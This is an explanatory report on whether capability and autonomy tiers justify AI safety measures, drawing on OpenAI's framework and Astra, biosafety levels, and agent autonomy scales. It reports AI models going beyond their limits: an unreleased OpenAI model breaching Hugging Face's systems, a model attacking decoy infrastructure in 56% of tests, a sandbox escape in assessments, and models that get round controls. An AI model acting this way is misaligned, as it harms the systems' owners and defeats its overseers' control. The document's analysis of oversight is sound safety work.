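# Whether fixed capability or autonomy levels can justify safety measures for AI systems

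## What a tier is and how it is used to justify a safety measure

Developers of advanced AI systems sort them into a few fixed, ordered classes and attach safety requirements to each class, and legislators have begun to do the same. Each class is a tier, though companies mostly call it a level. Some tiers are based on capability, which is what a system can do when competent people prompt and equip it. Others are based on autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. A company that adds a protection because its model has reached a certain tier is using the tier as a reason for the protection. The question is whether the tier is a good reason, and what else must be true for it to be one.

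OpenAI reasoned this way in September 2026. It had concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of two in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports evidence from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led assessments,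 it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse more cyber requests, added monitors that can stop unauthorised actions, and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the release statement published two days later, reported that Astra met the threshold and that the company had "accordingly" strengthened its protections, but it did not explain why meeting the threshold justified them.

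### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system belongs to tier T.
2. Without protection, systems in T pose risk R.
3. Safeguard M lowers R far enough, at an acceptable cost.
4. Therefore the system must have M.

The central table of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same structure, pairing each capability threshold with a risk of severe harm and a set of safeguard guidelines. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Any one of the four lines can fail while the others hold.

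The classification may be wrong, or nobody may yet know whether it is right. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, but it still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter AI Safety Level, one of its numbered sets of safeguards, before determining whether the model needed it. Such decisions replace line 1 with a weaker premise, that nobody has shown the system to be safely outside T. This premise is much easier to establish, but it justifies the safeguard only if applying it to a harmless system by mistake does little harm compared with leaving a dangerous system without it.

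The link between a tier and risk depends on a threat model, which is a description of who or what could cause harm with the system and by what steps. Threat models can change even when capabilities have not declined. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, although models had not become less persuasive. It had concluded that the risks of persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide remedies.

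On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection have to catch the remaining 8.5%. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that tasks running through its programming interface would then stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

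Even if the first three lines are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because a sufficient safeguard is not required if a cheaper or less intrusive one might work as well. The argument also needs the premise that no better alternative is available. OpenAI's framework also makes the requirement depend on other companies. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it judges that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. A model's required safeguards could therefore become weaker while the model stays in the same tier.

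### Capability, autonomy and risk

Line 2 moves from what a system can do to the harm it may cause, which is a different quantity. OpenAI measures capability by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in an actual setting, so it varies with who has access, what protections are in place and how well potential victims defend themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that developers largely control the danger of misuse, because whether anyone can use a system to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them.

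A model's autonomy depends partly on what it is permitted to do. The same model can work alone for hours in one product and wait for approval at every step in another. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity combines autonomy with capability, since the model must find and exploit security flaws "without human intervention". Elsewhere the company has separated the two. In 2025 it split its old "Model Autonomy" category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and the ability to replicate and resist shutdown, reasoning that self-improvement poses a distinct risk and needs its own tests.

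Astra shows that capability and risk can diverge. OpenAI planted decoy targets around the hardest tasks of a cyber evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates one tier lower, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The model in the higher tier behaved better on this measure, though OpenAI ran the test itself in a simulated environment and cautions that the figures do not describe normal use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach happened in July, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical.

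### What a tier can do, and in what sense it is fixed

People use tiers to describe systems, justify safeguards and predict what will happen. Success at one of these is no evidence of success at another. OpenAI's framework originally had four levels, but in 2025 the company dropped "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work. By that account, the two lower levels were only descriptions. OpenAI also uses its "High" threshold for self-improvement to make a prediction. A model reaches this threshold when its help is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which OpenAI takes as a sign that AI progress may be starting to reinforce itself. Only evidence of what happened after systems crossed the threshold can support that prediction. A careful definition can't, just as the levels of driving automation can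 divide the task between car and driver without settling how well the driver will perform.

The word "fixed" is also ambiguous. It can mean that someone wrote the definitions before the systems existed, or that a system keeps its label once assigned. OpenAI's tiers are fixed in the first sense. The company published its framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the top thresholds, and revised it in April 2025. The tiers are only loosely fixed in the second sense. OpenAI's policy calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how it deploys a model, such as publishing the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or letting customers fine-tune it, makes the old reports inapplicable. The company also treats any single round of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a system can do, as a lower bound on what users may later get from the system. It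 is therefore consistent to defend definitions written in advance while objecting to permanent labels.

Tiers form an ordinal scale, which ranks systems without measuring the distance between ranks. If one system is in a higher tier than another, that means only that it has crossed a threshold the other has not. Renumbering tiers 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 2, 50, 51 would leave the information in the scale unchanged. Differences, averages and ratios of tier numbers are therefore meaningless, and it doesn't follow from the numbers that a system at tier 4 is twice as dangerous as one at tier 2.

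Systems in the same tier can also differ considerably. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it also rates Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra solved 50.3% of the tasks on a demanding coding benchmark and that OpenAI still recommends Astra, among others, for the most complex coding. OpenAI says Terra matched Astra on a benchmark of professional work at a tenth of the price per token (the unit of text by which developers charge). Price matters to an attacker who wants to run thousands of attempts, but the label doesn't reflect it. A bigger problem is that Critical has no upper limit, so a model far stronger than Astra would get the same label, and safeguards that suffice for Astra might not suffice for it.

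### Biosafety levels and if-then commitments

The practice has a precedent in microbiology. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that the need for standard safety procedures came up at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and that the World Health Organization's first laboratory manual, with detailed requirements for the two highest containment levels, followed in 1983. Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups by the danger they pose to a healthy adult, and sort sets of precautions into four biosafety levels, from the ordinary laboratory to the sealed unit with air-supplied suits. Under the older approach, the risk group determined the biosafety level, so an organism in risk group 2 required biosafety level 2 regardless of what anyone did with it.

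Biologists have been moving away from that automatic link. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis bacteria, which expose staff to very different dangers in a sealed culture and in a concentrated pellet that someone is breaking up with ultrasound. The WHO's 2004 manual still tied precautions largely to the organism, while the 2020 edition starts from the activity. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* says that some organisms in risk group 3 can be handled safely at level 2 under certain conditions. This approach leaves more to the assessor's judgment, and Cena-Diez has yet to test whether different assessors using his procedure reach the same answer. His procedure still ends in a biosafety level, so biologists have kept tiers of precautions but no longer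 derive them from the organism alone. If a model corresponds to the organism and a deployment to the laboratory procedure, the precedent supports having tiers of safeguards more than it supports choosing safeguards by the model's tier.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels. These levels are an instance of a more general idea, the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. In his main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Y requires the developer to deploy the model only where determined users would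 reliably fail to extract such advice, and to store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model.

A company that makes such a commitment decides steps 2 and 3 of the four in advance and only has to classify the model when it arrives. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and urged companies to adopt it, acknowledges that this doesn't show whether a given commitment is wise. That depends on the particular risk, and his example assumes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

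### The case for tiers

If-then commitments appeal to Karnofsky because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does, and developers of harmless models bear no burden in the meantime. A rule written years earlier also settles part of the decision about a finished model before the pressure to release it peaks. OpenAI credits its framework with this sort of guidance, and it did delay parts of Astra's development and release, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The company attributes its two-week pause in some frontier training to the Hugging Face breach, which was an incident and not a tier. For Critical models, the 2025 text specified no safeguards and only committed OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked some out, which is useful but much less than line 3.

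Tiers also give competitors a common vocabulary. Rivals can argue about where to put a threshold, but it is much harder to see how they could hold each other to a promise to be careful. A company that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage, as OpenAI complained in November 2026 after pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models that September. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Amodei asked Congress for something similar in the same month. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his proposal would allow training or deployment to be blocked when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in protection.

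Finally, outsiders can check whether a company follows a published rule. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced that a rewrite was under way, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical, using essentially the 2025 definition. Outsiders can compare these events with what OpenAI said it expected, which they couldn't do if the company had promised only to use its best judgement. The classification itself is harder to check, because an internal group of OpenAI leaders decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, based on what the framework calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and much of that evidence stays inside the company.

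## How capability levels are defined

OpenAI defines each of its thresholds for a single kind of harm, such as cyberattack. Other scales cover capability as a whole or combine it with autonomy and intended use. Their designers have to decide whom to compare a system with and how to turn uneven abilities into one level. The right choices depend on whether people will use the level to track AI progress or to set safety duties.

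### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Software without AI is Level 0. A Level 1 ("Emerging") system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems (Levels 2 to 4) reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 ("Superhuman") system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of September 2023 were general but only Emerging because, although Competent at short essays and simple coding, they were still weak at mathematics and most other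 tasks.

The comparison group therefore changes from unskilled people to skilled adults and finally to all humans. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would use literate, fluent adults. A system's rating depends heavily on how strictly testers apply that condition, since a system at the 90th percentile of fluent English speakers might fall below the 50th among professional editors. Percentiles also give only ranks, so moving from the 50th to the 90th may take much more or much less improvement than moving from the 90th to the 99th.

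To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks or how many. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, and they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Because they lack such a benchmark, they call their own ratings approximate. They also rate what a system could do, which may be more than users get from it. For example, they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but think it might be only Competent in practice because most people struggle to write good prompts.

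The levels were designed to measure progress and assess risk. Requiring competence at most tasks makes sense for measuring progress towards generality, since a system with a few specialities shouldn't count as general. But it can hide the ability that matters for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering and no comparable ethical reasoning could be dangerous. If that system were weak at most other tasks, it would stay at Level 1, and a safeguard that began at Level 2 would not apply to it. Not all risks grow with the level, either. An Expert AGI might displace more workers than a Competent one but make fewer errors.

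"Levels of AGI" recommends that developers publish each model's mixture of levels, and that a future benchmark include the dangerous capabilities listed in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. A regulator who followed this advice would act on the specific capability, and the AGI level would add little to the decision.

### The OECD indicators

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) sets out nine separate scales of five levels each, covering abilities such as language, creativity, vision and robotic intelligence. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and a system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD wrote the scales for policymakers who need to understand how AI may affect schools and jobs. The levels differ in kind, so the scales are ordinal by design.

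Formal tests exist for only some of the levels. For the others, the OECD relied on competitions, studies of individual systems and expert judgement. For the vision scale, its experts examined 120 applications. Half were at level 2 and only three reached level 4. The experts put the field at level 3, the highest level at which some systems performed reliably. Such a rating describes the best that AI in general can do, so a regulator could not use it to decide what to require of the developer of a particular model. It also goes out of date quickly. The OECD settled its ratings in November 2024, and *From PISA to AI*, an article on its AI policy site, acknowledges that they needed updating for the systems of 2025.

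Even the OECD's nine separate scales don't capture much of the unevenness in AI systems' abilities. The OECD places both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. In problem solving, language models reach level 3 for handling problems stated in everyday language, but about level 1 for the kinds of problems they can handle. The lower levels of the creativity scale concern how valuable, novel and surprising the output is, while the upper levels concern the system's intentions and its ability to assess itself.

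The OECD suggests that its levels can help clarify when AI performance "may trigger ethical or safety concerns", and that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for AGI. But the levels describe abilities, so anyone who wanted to tie a safety requirement to one would first need a threat model. Because two of the scales concern manipulation and robotics, a system without a body could not count as AGI however well it reasoned. Safeguards required only once a system reached AGI in this sense might therefore come far too late.

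*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) also uses the levels to build an index of the gap between AI capabilities and what occupations require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs have the smallest total gap, and the OECD stresses that the measure does not predict job losses. Even as a measure of distance, the total needs careful interpretation because the levels are ordinal.

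### Tiers designed to set duties

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, designed its tiers as a basis for law. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) assigns a system to a tier by how many of three properties it has to a strong degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with none would carry no obligations, and a system with one would be subject to safety audits by national authorities. The developer of a system with two would have to register its training and show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised limit. A system with all three would require mathematical proof that people can control it and that it will never resist being turned off. A separate top tier, based only on computing power, would prohibit systems that use more than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second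 in use, until countries agree to lift the cap.

Only intelligence is measured against human experts, on the tasks a system does best or, for a general system, on a broad range of tasks. The institute explains all three properties with short definitions and examples but specifies no tests. Some of the resulting placements are odd. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in at least tier 2, with OpenAI's o3, a model that can answer doctoral-level science questions. A narrow program that designed toxins as well as an expert would be in tier 1, because simply counting the properties gives each the same weight and ignores what the system is for.

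These tiers would be a poor measure of progress. The institute regards GPT-3 and GPT-4 as strong in generality but not in intelligence, and neither acted autonomously, so both fall in tier 1 despite the large improvement from one to the other.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, attach duties mainly to access. Anyone may use their Tier 1 systems, which are for learning, and developers may publish the weights. Tier 2, for research and development, brings registration and identity checks as capability rises. In Tier 3, only vetted organisations get access, and the provider logs what they do. Four axes determine the tier: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the system's domain, and a combination of intended use and demonstrated safety. Each axis indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest indication wins:

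T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Toh and Jain accept three kinds of evidence of capability. Training compute is easy to measure but crude, so it can only set a minimum tier. Benchmarks are better, and tests for dangerous capabilities should count most at the decisive border between Tiers 2 and 3. A developer's declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it. Toh and Jain do not use a human reference group. For the border between Tiers 2 and 3, they want an independent body to apply the thresholds in existing company frameworks, so any weakness in those thresholds would also affect MAIAM.

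The number of Tier 3 systems would be a poor measure of progress, since a modest model enters Tier 3 as soon as its developer offers it for use in aviation. MAIAM is also a flawed guide to risk. Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse, but MAIAM gives each system the highest tier it reaches on any axis, which does not capture that effect. A system that reaches Tier 2 on all four axes gets the same tier as one that reaches it on a single axis.

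### How the combining rule changes the tier

The rule for combining scores can determine whether a system needs stricter safeguards, as three invented systems illustrate. Suppose evaluators score each system from 1 to 5 in four domains, and stricter safeguards begin at a combined score of 3.

| System | Biology | Cybersecurity | Programming | Planning | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
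| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |

System A ranks highest by minimum score, C by mean score and B by maximum score. The safeguards apply only to A under the minimum, to A and C under the mean, and to all three under the maximum. B is therefore exempt under both the minimum and the mean, even though it is the strongest in biology.

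Another problem with the mean is that it depends on how the ordinal levels are numbered. If the evaluators relabel level 5 as 10, the means become 3 for A, 3.75 for B and 3.5 for C, and B moves from last place to first, although the systems and their test results are unchanged. If they instead number the levels 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, A leads with 6, ahead of C with 5.75 and B with 3.25. The mean would have a fixed meaning only if each step between levels represented the same amount of capability or risk.

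This kind of relabelling doesn't change which domain is a system's weakest or strongest, so it doesn't undermine the use of minimums and maximums. But using them requires level 3 in biology to be comparable with level 3 in cybersecurity, which is hard to achieve. The OECD, for example, concedes that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

Which rule to use depends on how the harm would occur. The maximum makes sense if one ability is enough, as when a system can design a pathogen for someone who already has a laboratory. If an attack needs every ability on the list, the minimum fits better because the weakest ability limits the danger. A mean makes sense if strength in one domain compensates for weakness in another, provided that the levels are evenly spaced. A maximum can burden the makers of a highly capable but harmless specialist system, while a minimum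 can leave the public exposed to a dangerous one. Testing can show what a system does in each domain, but choosing a rule also requires a judgment about which of these errors is worse.

Existing scales can rate the same system very differently. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at the top level for narrow systems, and the Future of Life Institute puts it in its second-lowest tier. Toh and Jain would rate a system for biological design higher than a general-purpose system of equal capability.

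### Whether capability has a single dimension

The choice of rule would matter less if abilities rose together. If one system is at least as capable as another in every domain, it ranks at least as high by the minimum, the mean or the maximum, and relabelling the levels does not change that. Sceptics argue that AI does not develop this way. Language models wrote fluent essays before they could reliably count the letters in a word, and the OECD describes them as having broad factual knowledge but limited formal reasoning. If these systems have no underlying general ability, a general level does not measure anything.

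Defenders of a single dimension point to correlations between benchmark scores. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the same pattern holds for models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

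More recent evidence is stronger. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, covering 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with results on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations. The criterion chosen in advance supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its data come from Artificial Analysis too, so the two findings are not fully independent.

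Some of the correlation exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date accounts for about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. After adjusting for date, the factor's share falls to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range includes no fall. Zhu also hid each of the four benchmarks of paid or multi-step work in turn and estimated its scores from the remaining eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, with a typical error of nearly half a standard deviation. Using three factors raised the figure to 81%, but this small advantage reversed under a different family of statistical methods, so a single index seems to lose some information, but not much.

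In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found an even stronger common component, which accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77% after removing the trend over time. But he argues that models are beginning to specialise. On four benchmarks, the common component's share of the variation fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm a second factor.

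Krakauer's other evidence is that most correlations turn negative once he removes the common component. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average roughly −0.25, and his average is −0.24. The pattern among the individual pairs may be more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science are still positively correlated, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science are negatively correlated. Other researchers have found three factors or even eight, but as Zhu points out, the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

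The correlations are good evidence that a single number can rank general-purpose models, and continuous measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on this. They do not resolve the sceptics' concern about unevenness, because a correlation only compares models with one another. Even if every model were expert in chemistry and very poor at planning, scores for the two abilities could be perfectly correlated across models. Rating models by their weakest ability or by their strongest could then give the same order but would put each model in different tiers. Correlations among existing models also do not show which ability will arrive next.

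These studies also did not measure the dangerous abilities that safety rules are about. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, handling long documents, following instructions and paid or multi-step work. None tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the sample does not include specialised systems such as AlphaFold. An error of half a standard deviation may be tolerable on a leaderboard, but near a threshold it could decide whether a model gets safeguards. Evaluators can avoid that error by testing the dangerous ability directly and reporting it separately, as ability profiles do.

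## How autonomy levels are defined, and whether they predict human performance

Autonomy levels describe how a person and a machine divide a task, not just the machine. Engineers have used such scales since the 1970s for undersea vehicles, aircraft, power stations and cars. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have drawn on this history to test whether a system's level predicts how well its operators perform. This matters for AI because many safeguards rely on a person being able to step in when the system goes wrong.

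### Ten levels and four stages

MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the best-known scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprints the ten-level version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it presents a complete set of options, a shortlist or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without asking. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

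These steps are far from equal. If a distracted operator fails to respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Moving from level 7 to level 8 changes only the reporting. The definitions therefore don't justify treating each step as an equal increase in risk.

The ten levels also cover only how machines choose actions and carry them out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore distinguished four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The level of automation can differ between stages. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms and produce a diagnosis, while a doctor chooses the treatment and a pump delivers the drug.

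Rating each stage separately describes systems better but makes them harder to rank. If one hospital automates diagnosis and leaves treatment to doctors, and another does the reverse, evaluators can't say which is more automated overall without deciding how much each stage counts. They face the same problem when they combine biology and cybersecurity scores into one capability level.

### Levels of driving automation

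SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of automation for road vehicles in its standard J3016. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) says the levels differ in which driving tasks the system performs, who takes over if it fails, and whether it works only in certain conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something goes wrong | Where the system works |
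|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Certain conditions |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver | Certain conditions |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, when the car asks | Certain conditions |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Certain conditions |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a person could drive |

The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the car. British law sets its own threshold for self-driving vehicles in roughly the same place.

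An SAE level describes how driving is meant to be divided between a car and a person, not how well the car drives. A shuttle that can cope with only one quiet district is at level 4 if it never needs a person to take over there, while a car that handles most of a country's motorways is at level 3 if it sometimes does. The level is based on what drivers are supposed to do rather than what they actually do, so a level 2 car stays at level 2 even if its driver looks at his phone instead of watching the road.

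In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both control a car's speed or position. This omission keeps the scale simple, but a regulator who looked only at a car's level would miss two systems that can take control from the driver.

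### One agent at five levels

A car's autonomy level depends largely on how its manufacturer built it. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions with software tools, and its developer can much more easily change how work is divided between the agent and people. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent" and treats autonomy as one of five dimensions on which agents differ.

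*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. The paper's five levels correspond to five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user may be a person or another AI system.

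To show that an agent's autonomy level can be a design choice, Feng and colleagues imagine five versions of one agent. All five use the same model, tools and computer, and all receive the same request for help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

At level 1 the user is the operator and plans the research. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code. It takes no action until the user requests or approves it.

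At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the two divide the work. The agent might read and summarise reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents a reference, the user can take over its part.

The user of a level 3 agent acts as a consultant. The agent does the planning and the work, but asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take over or freely edit what it writes.

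At level 4, the agent involves the user only to get past an obstacle or to get approval for a consequential action. It might need a database password, or confirmation that the report will be in bullet points. At level 5, the agent chooses the data, writes the code and delivers a finished report. The user can only observe it through its activity logs or press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues did not build the five versions or compare their results, but their thought experiment still shows that a developer can change an agent's autonomy without altering the model. A safety rule based on autonomy could therefore treat two deployments of the same model differently.

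Whether an agent's autonomy level should determine its safety measures depends on how people use the controls. A user who approves everything without reading it gives a level 4 agent almost as much freedom as a level 5 agent, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem. They also criticise company policies whose thresholds depend on whether a model can complete a task alone. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn its own revenue, and a level 4 agent can't only because it must wait for approval. If a single click would let the level 4 agent succeed, the two pose similar risks.

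Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the agent stays within that level. The outside body would also run its own tests. Giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment could invalidate the certificate, in which case the developer would have to renew it.

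The test Feng and colleagues suggest for finding an agent's level is less convincing. An evaluator would have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone and rate it at level 5 if it reached a chosen success rate. Otherwise, a user would gradually become more involved, starting with simple approvals, until the agent succeeded. But the amount of help an agent needs depends on its competence as well as its design. Harder tasks would lower its level even if its developer had changed nothing. An incompetent agent that never consulted anyone might get a low rating or none at all, even though it would act without direction in use. Such ratings conflict with their definition of autonomy as something developers design.

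### Capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work for the oil company ExxonMobil, avoid this problem in *Separating Capability from Permission* by giving each system two ratings. They compare an AI agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

Their capability ratings run from C1 to C5. A C1 system recognises patterns when someone calls on it, and a C2 system reasons well enough to give advice. A C3 system can plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined. A C4 system can turn a goal into a many-step plan, and a C5 system could run an entire operation.

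The ratings for permitted autonomy run from A1 to A5. At A1 a person calls the agent for one limited task at a time, and at A2 the agent only makes recommendations. At A3 it acts under supervision, and a person must be able to approve its actions, reverse them or limit the damage. At A4 it pursues a goal without approval for each step, within limits that people set beforehand. At A5 it makes operational decisions by itself within an authorised policy.

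Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which limits how much autonomy it may have. A C4 system, for example, may operate at A4 at most. They then ask whether the risk at that autonomy level is acceptable and move down one level at a time until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues apply the method to two systems in use. The first divides a request among specialised agents, which locate a gap in drilling data, diagnose its cause and start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate this system C4 but run it at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 because it searches databases, interprets drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It operates at A2, where it can only advise, because mistakes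 are hard to undo once the wrong equipment is down a well, and there is often no independent way to check the system's conclusions.

Zheng and colleagues assess the risk to decide how much autonomy to allow, so the limit on autonomy is itself a safeguard. This reverses the four-step argument for tiers, which starts from the tier and ends with the safeguard. A reviewer who cited the resulting low autonomy level as independent evidence of low risk would be reasoning in a circle.

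Their evidence consists of two decisions by one company. They do not compare error rates under different permissions, and they have yet to study how much reviewers' ratings vary. The most important judgement, whether a risk is acceptable, comes from ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaire. The capability ceiling is also only a rule, so a careless company could still let a C2 system act unsupervised, and that system might be more dangerous than a closely supervised C4 system. Limits on permission have no effect on a system that can get round the controls, as happened when an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face.

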